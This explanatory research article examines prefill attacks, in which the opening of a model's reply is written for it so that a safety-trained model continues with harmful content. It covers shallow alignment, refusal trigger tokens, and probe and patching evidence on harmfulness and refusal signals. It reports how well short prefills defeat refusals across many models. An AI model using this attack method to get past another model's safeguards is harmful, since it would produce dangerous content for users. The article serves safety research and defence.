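# Internal states of language models continuing a prefilled harmful response

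## What a prefilled response is and how a model's internal states are read

Large language models are neural networks that continue text. Companies train them further to make chat assistants, and part of that training, called safety training, teaches them to decline requests for help with serious harm, such as building weapons. Whether a model refuses depends heavily on how its answer begins. If someone else writes the opening words of the answer, agreeing to the request, a model that would have refused will often continue and supply the harmful content. Writing those opening words is called prefilling, and the words themselves are a prefill. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, measured the effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. It refused all 100 harmful requests without a prefill, but only three of them with a short agreeable one.

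The request is identical in both conditions, so the model must process it differently. Researchers have examined models' internal states to find out how the processing differs and whether the model still represents the request as harmful while it writes the answer.

### From next tokens to prefills

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a request $x$, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. In symbols, the first token of the answer is

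$$y_1 \sim P(\cdot \mid x),$$

and each later token $y_t$ comes from $P(\cdot \mid x, y_1 \ldots y_{t-1})$. Every token, once drawn, becomes part of the input for all the tokens after it.

A conversation reaches the model as one string. Special tokens, which make up the chat format, mark where the user's turn starts and ends and where the model's turn starts. The tokens that open the model's turn, between the request and the response, are called the assistant header. The formulas omit the header because it is always present. Normally the software adds the header and the model writes everything after it.

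With a prefill, the software does not draw the first $k$ tokens at all. Someone fixes them as $\hat y_1 \ldots \hat y_k$, and the model's own writing starts one token later. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, write this as

$$y_{k+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid x, \hat y_1 \ldots \hat y_k).$$

The number $k$ is the prefill depth, and the prefill may be a few words or several sentences long. $P$ is the same function as before, with the same weights, and it has no separate input that records who wrote a token. The first few tokens matter so much because safety training changes the model's probabilities mainly there. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) named this pattern shallow alignment.

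Prefilling also has ordinary uses. In an example from DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)*, the caller starts the reply with the opening of a Python code block so that the model writes only code. Anthropic's API reference *Create a Message* has an example in which the prefilled answer to a multiple-choice question stops just before the letter, which the model then supplies. On Huawei Cloud, which hosts open-weight models, the caller puts the start of the reply in a final assistant message, turns on a setting that continues this message and turns off the one that would add a new header.

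The major providers DeepSeek (*Chat Completions API*), Moonshot AI, Mistral AI (*Prefix Use Cases*) and Alibaba Cloud document ways for callers to write the start of the model's turn. Anyone who runs open weights on their own machine can do this without a provider's permission. Anthropic no longer allows it on its newest models, and a prefilled request to either one returns an error, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*.

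### Hidden states

Inside the model, each token passes through a stack of layers. At every layer the model computes a vector for that token, a list of a thousand or more numbers, and this vector is the token's hidden state at that layer. Write it $h_t^{\ell}$ for token $t$ and layer $\ell$. Tokens exchange information through attention, an operation in which a token's new state takes in a weighted mix of material from the states of other tokens. In chat models of this kind attention looks only backwards:

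$$h_t^{\ell} = F_\ell\big(h_1^{\ell-1}, \ldots, h_t^{\ell-1}\big).$$

The model's internal state at a token can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so a prefill cannot change the states at the tokens of the request before it.

The model also computes its output from these states. The final-layer state at token $t$ gives the probabilities for token $t+1$, so in an ordinary reply the first token of the answer comes from the state at the last header token. Under a prefill, the model still computes the same distribution at that position, including the same probability of a refusal, but the software doesn't sample from it. The first sampled token comes from the state at the last prefilled token.

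### Probes

Hidden states are unlabeled vectors, so researchers usually train a probe to find out what information they contain. They collect hidden states from texts whose property they already know, such as whether a request is harmful or benign, and fit a small classifier that predicts the property from the vector. Kwon's harm probe, a typical example, is a logistic regression on the state at the last token of the prompt. It takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries and converts it to a score between 0 and 1. On Qwen2.5-1.5B it reached an AUC of 0.996. AUC is the probability that a randomly picked harmful prompt scores above a randomly picked benign one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation.

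A high score shows only that this classifier can predict the property from these states on text similar to the test text. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews an experiment in which Hewitt and Liang gave probes randomised labels, which could only be learned by memorising them. Non-linear probes often did well anyway. Linear probes were much less prone to this, which is one argument for keeping probes simple. The choice of training text also matters. Kwon's probe gave harmful prompts from its own source an average score of 0.97, but gave unsafe prompts from a collection with different phrasing only 0.49, so it had presumably learned, in part, how the prompts were phrased.

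Low probe scores are also ambiguous. The state may lack the property, or it may contain the property in a form that the probe's training didn't cover. This is a concern with prefills because states in the middle of an answer differ from states at the end of a prompt for many reasons, so a probe trained on prompts could fail on answers even if the information were still present.

A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, because researchers fit the probe after training the model and it plays no part in the model's predictions. Belinkov describes a test by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who built training data in which some property of the sentences had the same value in every example. Knowing the property could not help a model with its task on such data, but probes could still learn to predict it from the model's states. So a probe may find harm in a hidden state even if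 the model doesn't use that information to pick the next token. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal workings, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to be careful about what they conclude from the mere presence of information in a network. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects more bluntly that correlations are easy to find, and discusses the obvious next step of altering the activity and seeing what follows.

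### Directions, patching and knockouts

A direction is a single line in the space of hidden states, and researchers can use it both to read a model's state and to alter it. A common way to find one is to subtract the average state over benign requests from the average over harmful requests. In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) instead start with words that belong to refusals and words that describe harm, then identify which directions in the hidden states push the model's later output towards those words. This gives separate measures of two signals that are easy to confuse. The harmfulness signal distinguishes harmful text from benign text, while the refusal signal predicts or promotes declining.

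For a unit vector $u$ along the direction, the reading at token $t$ is the cosine $c_t = \langle h_t/\lVert h_t\rVert,\, u\rangle$. Raw values are hard to compare between the header and the response, so Yang and colleagues convert them to

$$z_t = \frac{c_t - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for benign text at the same type of position. Zero then means "looks like ordinary benign text here". As a reading, $z_t$ has the same limits as a probe's score.

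To test whether a direction affects what the model writes, researchers add it to the states during a run, $h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha u$, and observe the output. A large enough change in any direction can derail the text, so the experiment also needs a change of equal size in an unrelated direction for comparison. Kwon added the harm direction at the response tokens of prefilled answers, and refusal returned for 48% of harmful requests, compared with an average of 14% for 24 random directions of the same size. The harm direction therefore does affect refusal, though part of the raw effect came from general disturbance. This shows that the model can respond to the signal when someone amplifies it, but not whether the model relied on the signal in the unmodified run.

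Adding a direction is a mild form of patching, which means replacing or adding to hidden states during a run. Replacing a whole state is more disruptive, and the results can mislead badly. Kwon replaced the state at the start of the response with the average state from harmful prompts, and refusal returned in 100% of cases. The average state from benign prompts had the same effect, also in 100% of cases. Refusal returned because the swap had disrupted the continuation of the prefill, whatever the new state contained. With a proper control, patching can show that a given change to a state is enough to change the output. It gives little evidence about whether the model normally produces the output that way. A patch that has no effect is also weak evidence, since the same information may be stored in several places.

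In an attention knockout, the experimenter blocks chosen tokens from attending to chosen earlier tokens, for instance the early free tokens from attending to the prefill, without editing the states directly. If the harmful continuation stops, it depended on that link. Here too the result needs a control, because any large cut in attention may damage the text. When Kwon blocked the early response from attending to the prefill, refusal rose by 21 percentage points (95% interval 12 to 30); removing an equal amount of attention to other tokens did not have this effect. A knockout cannot show which information passed along the link, whether tone, topic, grammar or some sign of having already agreed. It can also miss a dependence on the prefill, because later tokens may get the same information from a token in between that has already attended to it.

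### Persist, fade or be overridden

There are three candidate answers to what becomes of the harmfulness signal once a model continues a harmful opening.

- **It persists.** A probe or direction goes on separating harmful cases from benign ones at the response tokens, about as well as it did at the header.
- **It fades.** The separation shrinks at later tokens, perhaps down to the benign level. If the fading is also what lets the harmful text through, then restoring the signal to its earlier strength should bring refusals back.
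- **It is overridden.** The signal stays readable but has no effect on the output. Removing it would leave the continuation as it was.

A reading alone cannot separate an overridden signal from one that persists and still has some force, since both are readable. For that one needs an intervention, or at least a set of requests where some prefilled answers end in refusal and others do not, so that one can check whether a stronger signal goes with more refusals. (That comparison is still a correlation, only a more relevant one.)

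The three answers sound like rivals. They are rivals only at a single token position, and a prefilled conversation has several kinds of position:

| | Request | Header | Forced tokens | Free tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | $x_1 \ldots x_n$ | $a$ | $\hat y_1 \ldots \hat y_k$ | $y_{k+1}, y_{k+2}, \ldots$ |
| Who supplies them | the user | the chat software | whoever writes the prefill | the model |
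| What their states can draw on | the request so far | the request and the header | the request, the header and the forced tokens so far | everything so far |
| What happens to the next-token prediction | unused | unused, though it would have begun the model's own answer | unused, except at $\hat y_k$, where it gives the first free token | it gives the next free token |

Suppose a harmful request is followed by a 20-token prefill. The harmfulness signal persists at $x_1 \ldots x_n$ and at $a$, where it is exactly what it would have been without the prefill. If a direction gives a lower value at $\hat y_{20}$ than at $a$, but still above the benign average, the signal has partly faded. If a probe still identifies the case as harmful from $y_{21}$ onward, but the model writes the harmful answer anyway and deleting what the probe reads doesn't change the text, the signal is overridden at those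 tokens. Researchers could therefore correctly report persistence if they measured only at the header, or fading if they compared $a$ with $\hat y_{20}$.

The refusal signal should be measured separately along the same sequence, because it can diverge from the harmfulness signal. Yang and colleagues followed both from the header through the forced tokens and found that both weakened, but by the end of the prefill the refusal signal had fallen to the benign level while the harmfulness signal stayed above it. These readings fit equally well with a harmfulness signal that is overridden and with one that still pushes the model towards refusal, but too weakly to make it refuse.

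## Why safety training acts mostly on the first response tokens

Chat and safety training turns a base model into an aligned model. The two models share a vocabulary, so researchers can give them the same text and compare their next-token probabilities at every position. Where the probabilities match, the training has not changed what the model would write next.

### Where aligned and base models differ

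The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $P$ is the aligned model's distribution over the next token and $Q$ is the base model's, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)},$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical, and it is large when the aligned model favours tokens that the base model considers unlikely. Suppose, for simplicity, that only two tokens are possible, one that starts a refusal and one that starts a compliant answer. If the aligned model gives the refusal token 0.97 and the base model gives it 0.10, the divergence is about 2.1. If the values are 0.01 and 0.0001, it is only about 0.04, even though the aligned model is a hundred times likelier to refuse. A low divergence can therefore hide a large relative change in a rare event.

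Qi and colleagues measured the divergence along harmful text. They took the 330 harmful requests of a benchmark called HEx-PHI and generated a harmful answer to each with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. They then fed the requests and answers to two pairs of models, the aligned and base versions of Llama-2-7B and of Gemma-7B, and computed at each position $k$

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\big\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big).$$

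Here $x$ is the request and $y_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before token $k$. In both pairs the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

After a prefill of $k-1$ tokens, a model starts generating at position $k$ in this measurement. With no prefill, it starts at $k=1$, where training has changed the token probabilities most. After a 19-token harmful prefill, it starts at $k=20$, where the probabilities are much closer to the base model's.

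The decline with position is probably not specific to safety. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Lin and colleagues that aligned and base models differ less as the response gets longer. Those differences reflect everything the developers did to the base model, including training in chat style, so one can't attribute all of the early divergence to refusal.

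### Refusal openings and safety trigger tokens

Aligned models tend to open their refusals with the same few phrases. On the HEx-PHI requests, Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and that the aligned Gemma model began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, call the first few tokens of a refusal "safety trigger tokens". On requests from a different benchmark, they found that 96% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals started with "I cannot fulfill" and the other 4% with "I apologize".

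To see how much of the safety came from these openings, Qi and colleagues prefilled the base models' responses with them. This reverses harmful prefilling, since a model without safety training continues from the start of a refusal. GPT-4 judged whether each finished answer was harmful.

| Model and opening | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B | Harmful answers, Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no fixed opening | 68.6% | 85.4% |
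| Base model, "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| Base model, "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| Base model, "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Aligned model, no fixed opening | 0% | 2.1% |

The base Gemma model gave fewer harmful answers when its response began with the longest refusal opening in the table than the aligned model gave with no prefilled opening. A bare apology worked less well, presumably because an apology can also introduce an answer. Qi and colleagues attribute the effect to the base models' original training, since in ordinary text a sentence that starts by declining to do something seldom goes on to do it. Safety training can therefore work by making the opening of a refusal likely, because the base model already tends to continue such an opening as a refusal.

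Gu and colleagues built a defence, D-STT, on the same effect. It counts which tokens open a model's refusals and uses those counts to choose the first token of every new response. D-STT substantially reduced harmful output under eight kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around refusal). A prefill defeats this defence because whoever writes the prefill chooses the first token.

### Why training leaves the later tokens alone

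Part of the reason lies in the training examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate responses that people have written, and Qi and colleagues point out that people don't naturally write a response that starts to comply and then refuses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own responses and training favours those that score well. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it hardly ever incurs a penalty for continuing one. Neither method gives the model much practice in the situation that a prefill creates. (Training on examples that do contain such recoveries raises the divergence at later tokens.)

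Gu and colleagues add that the training methods discourage large changes to the model. RLHF usually includes a penalty for KL divergence from the starting model, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, has a similar constraint. Qi and colleagues describe a KL "budget" that safety training uses mostly on the first tokens.

The base-model figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the change needed for safety falls on the opening tokens. If a base model answers safely with probability $r$, the smallest divergence from it over whole responses that makes a model always safe is $-\ln r$. A model achieves this minimum by keeping the base model's safe responses in their original proportions and dropping the others. For Llama-2-7B, $r$ is $1 - 0.686 = 0.314$, which gives a divergence of 1.16. After the opening "I apologize, but I cannot",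 the base model is already safe with probability 0.979, so the remaining divergence is $-\ln 0.979$, or about 0.02. Roughly 98% of the necessary change therefore falls on the opening. The estimate treats an average over requests as if it applied to each request, and real training need not reach the minimum. Still, a penalty on divergence from the base model clearly favours a change at the start.

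Safety training's smaller effect on later tokens still needs explaining, because supervised fine-tuning trains the model on every token of a refusal, and a refusal can run to hundreds of tokens.

Lyu and colleagues attribute this concentration on the first tokens to what they call autoregressive consistency, a language model's tendency to continue a text the way it began. Formally, they assume that for any small $\epsilon$ there is a position $t_c$ after which the base model gives the actual next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, in harmful answers as well as refusals. Kwon similarly reports that a prefill also removes the refusals that a base model gives, which suggests a general tendency to continue the text rather than something that safety training added.

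Training works by gradients. For each token the loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, and the gradient shows how to change the weights to reduce that loss. It reaches the weights through the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. For the correct token's logit $z$,

$$\frac{\partial(-\ln p)}{\partial z} = p - 1.$$

In an example refusal, the base model gives the opening word a probability of 0.01, a word in the next phrase 0.5, and a word near the end 0.98.

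| Base probability of the correct token | Gradient on its logit | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.98 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

The opening word produces a training signal about fifty times as strong as the one from the word near the end, which the base model would have written anyway.

Training on other contexts also does little to change near-certain predictions. Let $A_t$ be the matrix of derivatives of the next-token probabilities with respect to the logits. Lyu and colleagues prove that $\lVert A_t\rVert_F^2 < 2\epsilon$ at every position after $t_c$, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. When one token has nearly all the probability, a small change in the logits barely alters the distribution. Learning to refuse could in principle change how the model continues a prefilled harmful response, even if the training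 data contains no such continuations. But this side effect is small if the base model already gives nearly all the probability to one token at each position in the continuation.

Both results hold at the start of training, while the weights are still those of the base model. To extend them, Lyu and colleagues track how much the late predictions can loosen. If $\epsilon_j$ is the bound after $j$ updates, then

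$$\epsilon_{j+1} = \epsilon_j + C\sqrt{2\epsilon_j}\;\eta\,\lVert\nabla L\rVert + \tfrac{B}{2}\,\eta^2\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the whole loss, $C$ limits how strongly the logits respond to the weights, and $B$ limits the curvature of the late predictions. When $\epsilon$ starts small, the middle term is also small and the bound grows slowly. By the theorem, the aligned model's late predictions end within a chosen tolerance of the base model's if the step size is small enough.

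### Checking the argument against its own data

Researchers can measure the assumption behind the theorem. Lyu and colleagues gave base Llama-2-7B and base Llama-3.1-8B 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and recorded the probability the models assigned to each actual next token. For both refusals and harmful answers, the average probability rose sharply after the first positions and then levelled off at around 0.5. The theorem requires values close to 1.

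Lyu and colleagues acknowledge the gap and call their finding a soft version of the assumption. They argue that 0.5 is already high for open-ended prose, because the same thing can usually be worded in several ways. That is a fair defence of the general idea, but the bound excludes nothing at this probability. When the probability is 0.5, $\epsilon$ must be at least 0.5, so the limit $2\epsilon$ is at least 1, and the quantity it limits is below 1 for every possible distribution.

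The gradient argument also becomes much weaker. Since the magnitude is $1-p$, an average probability of 0.5 means an average magnitude of 0.5. The gradient on a typical late token's logit is then about half as large as that on a very surprising opening token's, compared with one fiftieth in the idealised case. There are also far more late tokens than early ones. For example, a refusal that Qi and colleagues quote from Llama-2-7B-Chat is 325 tokens long. The summed magnitude of the late gradients, ignoring direction, would therefore be many times that of the early ones.

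Safety training may still act mostly on the first tokens because the gradients there point in similar directions across examples. Refusals open in nearly the same way every time, as the counts of trigger tokens show, so these gradients should add up. Later in a refusal, when a base model gives the next word a probability of 0.5, the alternatives are often other ways of phrasing the same refusal. The gradient at that token favors a wording that differs from one example to the next, so over many examples these gradients should partly cancel. This is a conjecture, since Lyu and colleagues measured probabilities and not the directions of gradients, but it would explain shallow alignment even if the base model is not nearly certain of late tokens.

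The theorem also covers training only while the total movement of the weights stays small, so more updates require smaller steps. Yet the weights must move far enough to turn compliant openings into refusals, which Lyu and colleagues assume happens. Whether an actual safety-training run meets both requirements is an empirical question.

Qi and colleagues measured gradients at each token while fine-tuning the aligned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, which removes its refusals. The loss and gradients were far larger at the first few response tokens than at later ones, and the model's probabilities shifted most there. After six updates, the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the model produces harmful content, had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%. Larger changes at the first few tokens are what one would expect if most of the safety training's effect was there. This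 is indirect evidence about the original training, which started from a different model and had different targets.

If the account is broadly right, the divergence should concentrate at the point that determines whether a response refuses or complies, which need not be the opening. *ShallowDefend* (2026) provides a test by training a model to write an assessment of the conversation and then a token that states its decision. The divergence between the aligned model and an unaligned counterpart spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision token and then faded. The trained model was no longer shallowly aligned in the original sense, but its later text still followed from an earlier decision, with little further difference between the models.

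*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety before they answer. On safety data, the trained model's divergence from the base model stayed high through both the reasoning and the final answer, while on general data it stayed very low. So the concentration at the opening depends on how developers train for safety. High divergence late in a response shows only that the model's probabilities there differ from the base model's, not that the model would refuse after a harmful prefill.

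### How refusal falls with prefill depth

If alignment is shallow, refusal should drop quickly as the prefill gets longer, because each forced token takes the model further from the positions that training changed. Qi and colleagues tested this by prefilling the first $k$ tokens of their harmful answers and letting the aligned models continue. Attack success rose from near zero to over 50% as $k$ increased.

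*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to much longer prefills and newer models. The researchers fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests, collected answers that averaged more than 3,500 tokens, and used the first $d$ tokens of each as the prefill. They checked the tested model's next 50 tokens for standard refusal phrases. On AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, a 25-token prefill cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10% in models including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but its refusal rate was below 25% with a 100-token prefill.

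Lyu and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat after an extra round of ordinary refusal training, as the undefended baseline in their experiments. They measured the share of continuations that contained no phrase from a list of refusals within 50 tokens.

| Source | Model | Forced tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | several chat models | 25 | under 10% refuse |
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | under 25% refuse |
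| Zhang and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | 500 | 0 to 1.3% refuse, depending on the request set |
| Lyu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat, extra refusal training | 25 | 75.3% show no refusal phrase |
| Lyu and colleagues | the same | 50 | 80.4% show no refusal phrase |
| Lyu and colleagues | the same | 100 | 84.3% show no refusal phrase |

Most of the fall in refusal rate happens within the first 25 tokens. For the Llama model, going from 25 to 100 tokens adds only nine points to the fall, so extra ordinary refusal training evidently did little to protect it at any of these depths. Other models' refusal rates fall more gradually, and Claude Sonnet 4's dropped to between 0 and 15% as Zhang and colleagues extended the prefill towards 2,500 tokens.

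The numbers are not directly comparable. A search for stock phrases misses refusals that use unusual wording or come after the fiftieth token, and it counts a continuation that drifts into harmless text as a failure to refuse. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether the output was harmful, a stricter criterion for success, which may partly explain their lower figure.

A 100-token harmful prefill also contains more harmful content than a 10-token one, establishes the style of the answer more firmly and may already have supplied some of what the user asked for. The curves therefore don't show that position alone matters. In Kwon's experiment, a short agreeable opening removed nearly all refusals from a small model before any substantial harmful text had appeared.

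Results from 2026 show no general improvement in resistance to prefills. Struppek and colleagues obtained harmful answers from all 50 open-weight models they tested and found that larger models were generally no more resistant. They counted a request as successful if any of many prefills worked. Anthropic reports in its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model does better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures but is slightly more susceptible to prefills. Lyu and colleagues found that harmful text placed later in a response can also redirect it, even after a refusal has begun.

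### What output probabilities leave undecided

All of this evidence concerns what models write or how likely they are to write it. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) notes that the original definition was behavioural and that later studies looked for a similar concentration inside the network. One traced safety behaviour in Llama models to 50 attention heads, and another attributed over 90% of the causal effect on safety to 5% of neurons. These studies show which parts of the network matter, whereas the KL measurements show at which tokens the output changes. Neither kind of concentration implies the other, since a small set of heads could act at every token and a change confined to the opening could involve the whole network.

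*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, discusses the broader hypothesis that post-training changes refusals and other visible behaviour more readily than knowledge or reasoning. According to the survey, existing evidence fits this hypothesis in some models but does not establish that post-training affects only style or leaves the main reasoning circuits unchanged.

A low divergence at a late token constrains the models' internal states even less. Because the output comes from the final-layer state, an aligned model and its base model can make similar next-token predictions while their states in earlier layers differ. The aligned model might have a stronger refusal signal than the base model but still give a refusal token only a 1% probability, which would barely increase the divergence.

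The comparison also treats the base model as the baseline, but a base model may represent harm too. It has been trained on a great deal of text about crime, weapons and injury, and it may well distinguish a harmful answer from a harmless one without any tendency to refuse. Twenty tokens into a harmful answer, the two models would give similar probabilities if neither represented the harm, or if both represented it without this leading either to refuse.

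## The harm signal stored for the request

A prefill comes after the request, and tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so the prefill doesn't change the hidden states at the request or the harmfulness signal in them. This doesn't establish how strong the signal is, whether it affects the outcome, or whether it represents harm at all.

### Why a prefill cannot change these states

Take a request $x$ followed by the assistant header, and let $T$ be the position of the last header token. Run the model once on this text alone and once with a prefill $\hat y_1 \ldots \hat y_k$ added. Below the first layer, the vector for each token depends only on the token and its position, so the two runs agree at every position up to $T$. Now suppose they agree up to $T$ at layer $\ell-1$. The state $h_t^{\ell} = F_\ell(h_1^{\ell-1}, \ldots, h_t^{\ell-1})$ takes no input from tokens after $t$, so the runs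 also agree at layer $\ell$. Repeating the step up the stack gives

$$h_t^{\ell}(x, \hat y_1 \ldots \hat y_k) = h_t^{\ell}(x) \quad \text{for every } t \le T \text{ and every layer } \ell.$$

Any probe or direction applied to these states must give the same reading in both runs.

The harmfulness signal persists at the request and the header because of the architecture. The same would be true in a network with random weights and under a prefill of any length. Kwon acknowledges this, calling the states "bit-for-bit identical" and saying that they stay intact for structural reasons. Software that runs language models relies on the same property when it stores its computations for earlier tokens and reuses them for each new one.

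The signal might still have been weak from the start, and checking this requires measurements. A model might comply after a prefill mainly on requests that it had only weakly represented as harmful, in which case there would be little signal to override.

### Harm scores on the requests that flip

Kwon trained a harm probe for each of four small chat models, using harmful requests from AdvBench and benign ones from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. All four models received the same short, agreeable prefill.

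| Model | Refusal, no prefill | Refusal, prefill | Probe AUC | Mean harm score, requests complied with after the prefill | Mean harm score, benign requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% | 0.996 | 0.975 | 0.055 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 5% | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.048 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63% | 0% | 0.990 | 0.958 | 0.044 |
| Phi-3-mini-3.8B | 100% | 0% | 0.998 | 0.907 | 0.122 |

With the prefill, the models complied with 95 to 100% of the harmful requests, and the requests they complied with had mean harm scores of 0.91 to 0.98. So the prefill worked even on requests that the models represented as harmful. Results were similar in two larger models, though the prefill was less effective. Refusal fell from 98% to 24% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 15% in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium, where the requests it complied with had a mean harm score of 0.96.

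Kwon counted any answer without a phrase from a fixed list of refusals as compliance, so harmless evasions could count too. Of 50 longer outputs from Qwen2.5-1.5B, 48 had no refusal phrase, and Kwon read those and judged 45 harmful. In the other three models, an automatic rule flagged substantive harmful content in 69 to 95% of the non-refusals.

Kwon also reports that the requests Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with scored as high as the ones it refused, 0.975 against 0.966. This comparison is almost uninformative because the "refused" group is the set of harmful requests without the prefill, so nearly every request appears in both groups with the same hidden state. Testing whether the strength of the signal matters would require a prefill after which the model still refuses some requests.

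### A weaker prefill

For this test, Kwon used an opening that acknowledges the request without agreeing to it. Of 70 harmful requests, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 41 and complied with 29. The harm score's AUC for predicting this split is the probability that a random refused request has a higher score than a random request the model complied with. It was 0.63 at the middle layer that Kwon used for most experiments and 0.72 at the best layer. Neither the length of the request nor its number of alarming words predicted the split (AUC 0.50 to 0.54), and the harm score's AUC was 0.73 after adjusting for both.

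Harm scores predict, to some extent, which requests the model refuses. They should not if a prefill simply disconnected the stored signal from the output. More likely, the signal pushes towards refusal, the prefill pushes towards compliance, and a strong enough prefill outweighs the signal on almost every request. Kwon calls the signal "overpowered". If this is right, the signal would affect the output again with a weaker prefill.

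The evidence for this is thin. The 1,189 possible pairs of a refused request and one that was not refused come from only 70 requests, 41 refused and 29 not. Hanley and McNeil's standard approximation for the uncertainty of an AUC gives 0.63 a 95% interval of roughly 0.50 to 0.76, which includes chance. The 0.72 is further from chance, but it is the highest AUC among many layers, and picking the highest inflates the estimate. Kwon also did not hold topic, severity or formality fixed. More serious requests might score higher on the probe and also be refused more often for a separate reason, in which case the signal that the probe measures would play no part in the refusals. A classifier that Kwon trained on the outcome itself, using states near the start of the answer, reached an AUC of about 0.85, so the harm score does not capture much of what decides these cases.

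The split may also depend partly on the particular pretraining run that produced the model. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to one-billion-parameter models from separate pretraining runs on the same data. They recorded how often each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts got past each model. These rates correlated at 0.984 between two models from the same pretraining run and at 0.811 between models from separate runs. Their attacks were in the request and not in a prefill, but the requests on which a weak prefill works may well also differ between pretraining runs.

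### Registering harm and declining

Another problem with Kwon's training data is that most of the models refuse nearly all of the harmful requests and few of the benign ones. A probe that separates the two groups might therefore have learned to detect a coming refusal instead of harm.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to distinguish how models represent harmfulness from how they represent refusal. They compared hidden states at the last token of the user's request ($t_{\text{inst}}$) and the last token of the header ($t_{\text{post-inst}}$). Both states can contain information from the whole request. The researchers looked at the header because models often stop refusing a harmful request when someone deletes the header tokens.

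They located two clusters of states at each position, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it accepted. They then checked which cluster was closer to the states for the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests that it accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At $t_{\text{inst}}$, the mistakes were closer to the cluster of requests with the same harmfulness, so accepted harmful requests lay near refused harmful ones. At $t_{\text{post-inst}}$, they were closer to the cluster of requests that the model had answered the same way, so accepted harmful requests lay near accepted harmless ones.

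Subtracting the centre of one cluster from that of the other gives a harmfulness direction at $t_{\text{inst}}$ and a refusal direction at $t_{\text{post-inst}}$. Zhao and colleagues report that the two are nearly perpendicular in Llama 2, with a cosine of about 0.1. But adding either one to the states of a harmless request makes the model refuse it, so refusals can't be used to show that the directions do different things.

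To distinguish a harm signal from a refusal signal, Zhao and colleagues appended to each request a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". A harmful request then called for the agreeable "Certainly", while a harmless one called for "No", which resembles a refusal.

| Request and unmodified answer | Change to the hidden states | Answer |
|---|---|---|
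| Harmless, "No" | add the harmfulness direction | "Certainly" |
| Harmless, "No" | add the refusal direction | "No" |
| Harmful, "Certainly" | subtract the harmfulness direction | "No" |
| Harmful, "Certainly" | add the refusal direction | "No" |

The harmfulness direction changed the model's answer about harm in both cases. The second row is weak evidence because the answer was "No" anyway. In the last row, which is more informative, adding the refusal direction to a harmful request made the model deny the harm, although the same direction makes it decline in an ordinary conversation. A direction that lowered the model's assessment of harm would be unlikely to produce refusals, so the simplest explanation is that the refusal direction favours negative words, whatever they mean in context. "Refusal direction" may therefore be an inaccurate name, since answering "No" to a question is different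 from declining to answer it. The test still shows that the harmfulness direction is different from the refusal direction.

Fine-tuning can also separate the two signals. Zhao and colleagues tested models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests and found that the harmfulness signal had hardly changed.

A prefill doesn't change the model's state at $t_{\text{inst}}$ or at $t_{\text{post-inst}}$, the end of the header. When a prefill makes a model comply with a harmful request it would have refused, its state at the end of the header therefore still resembles refusal. That state resembles acceptance when the model complies without a prefill, though the two answers may look alike.

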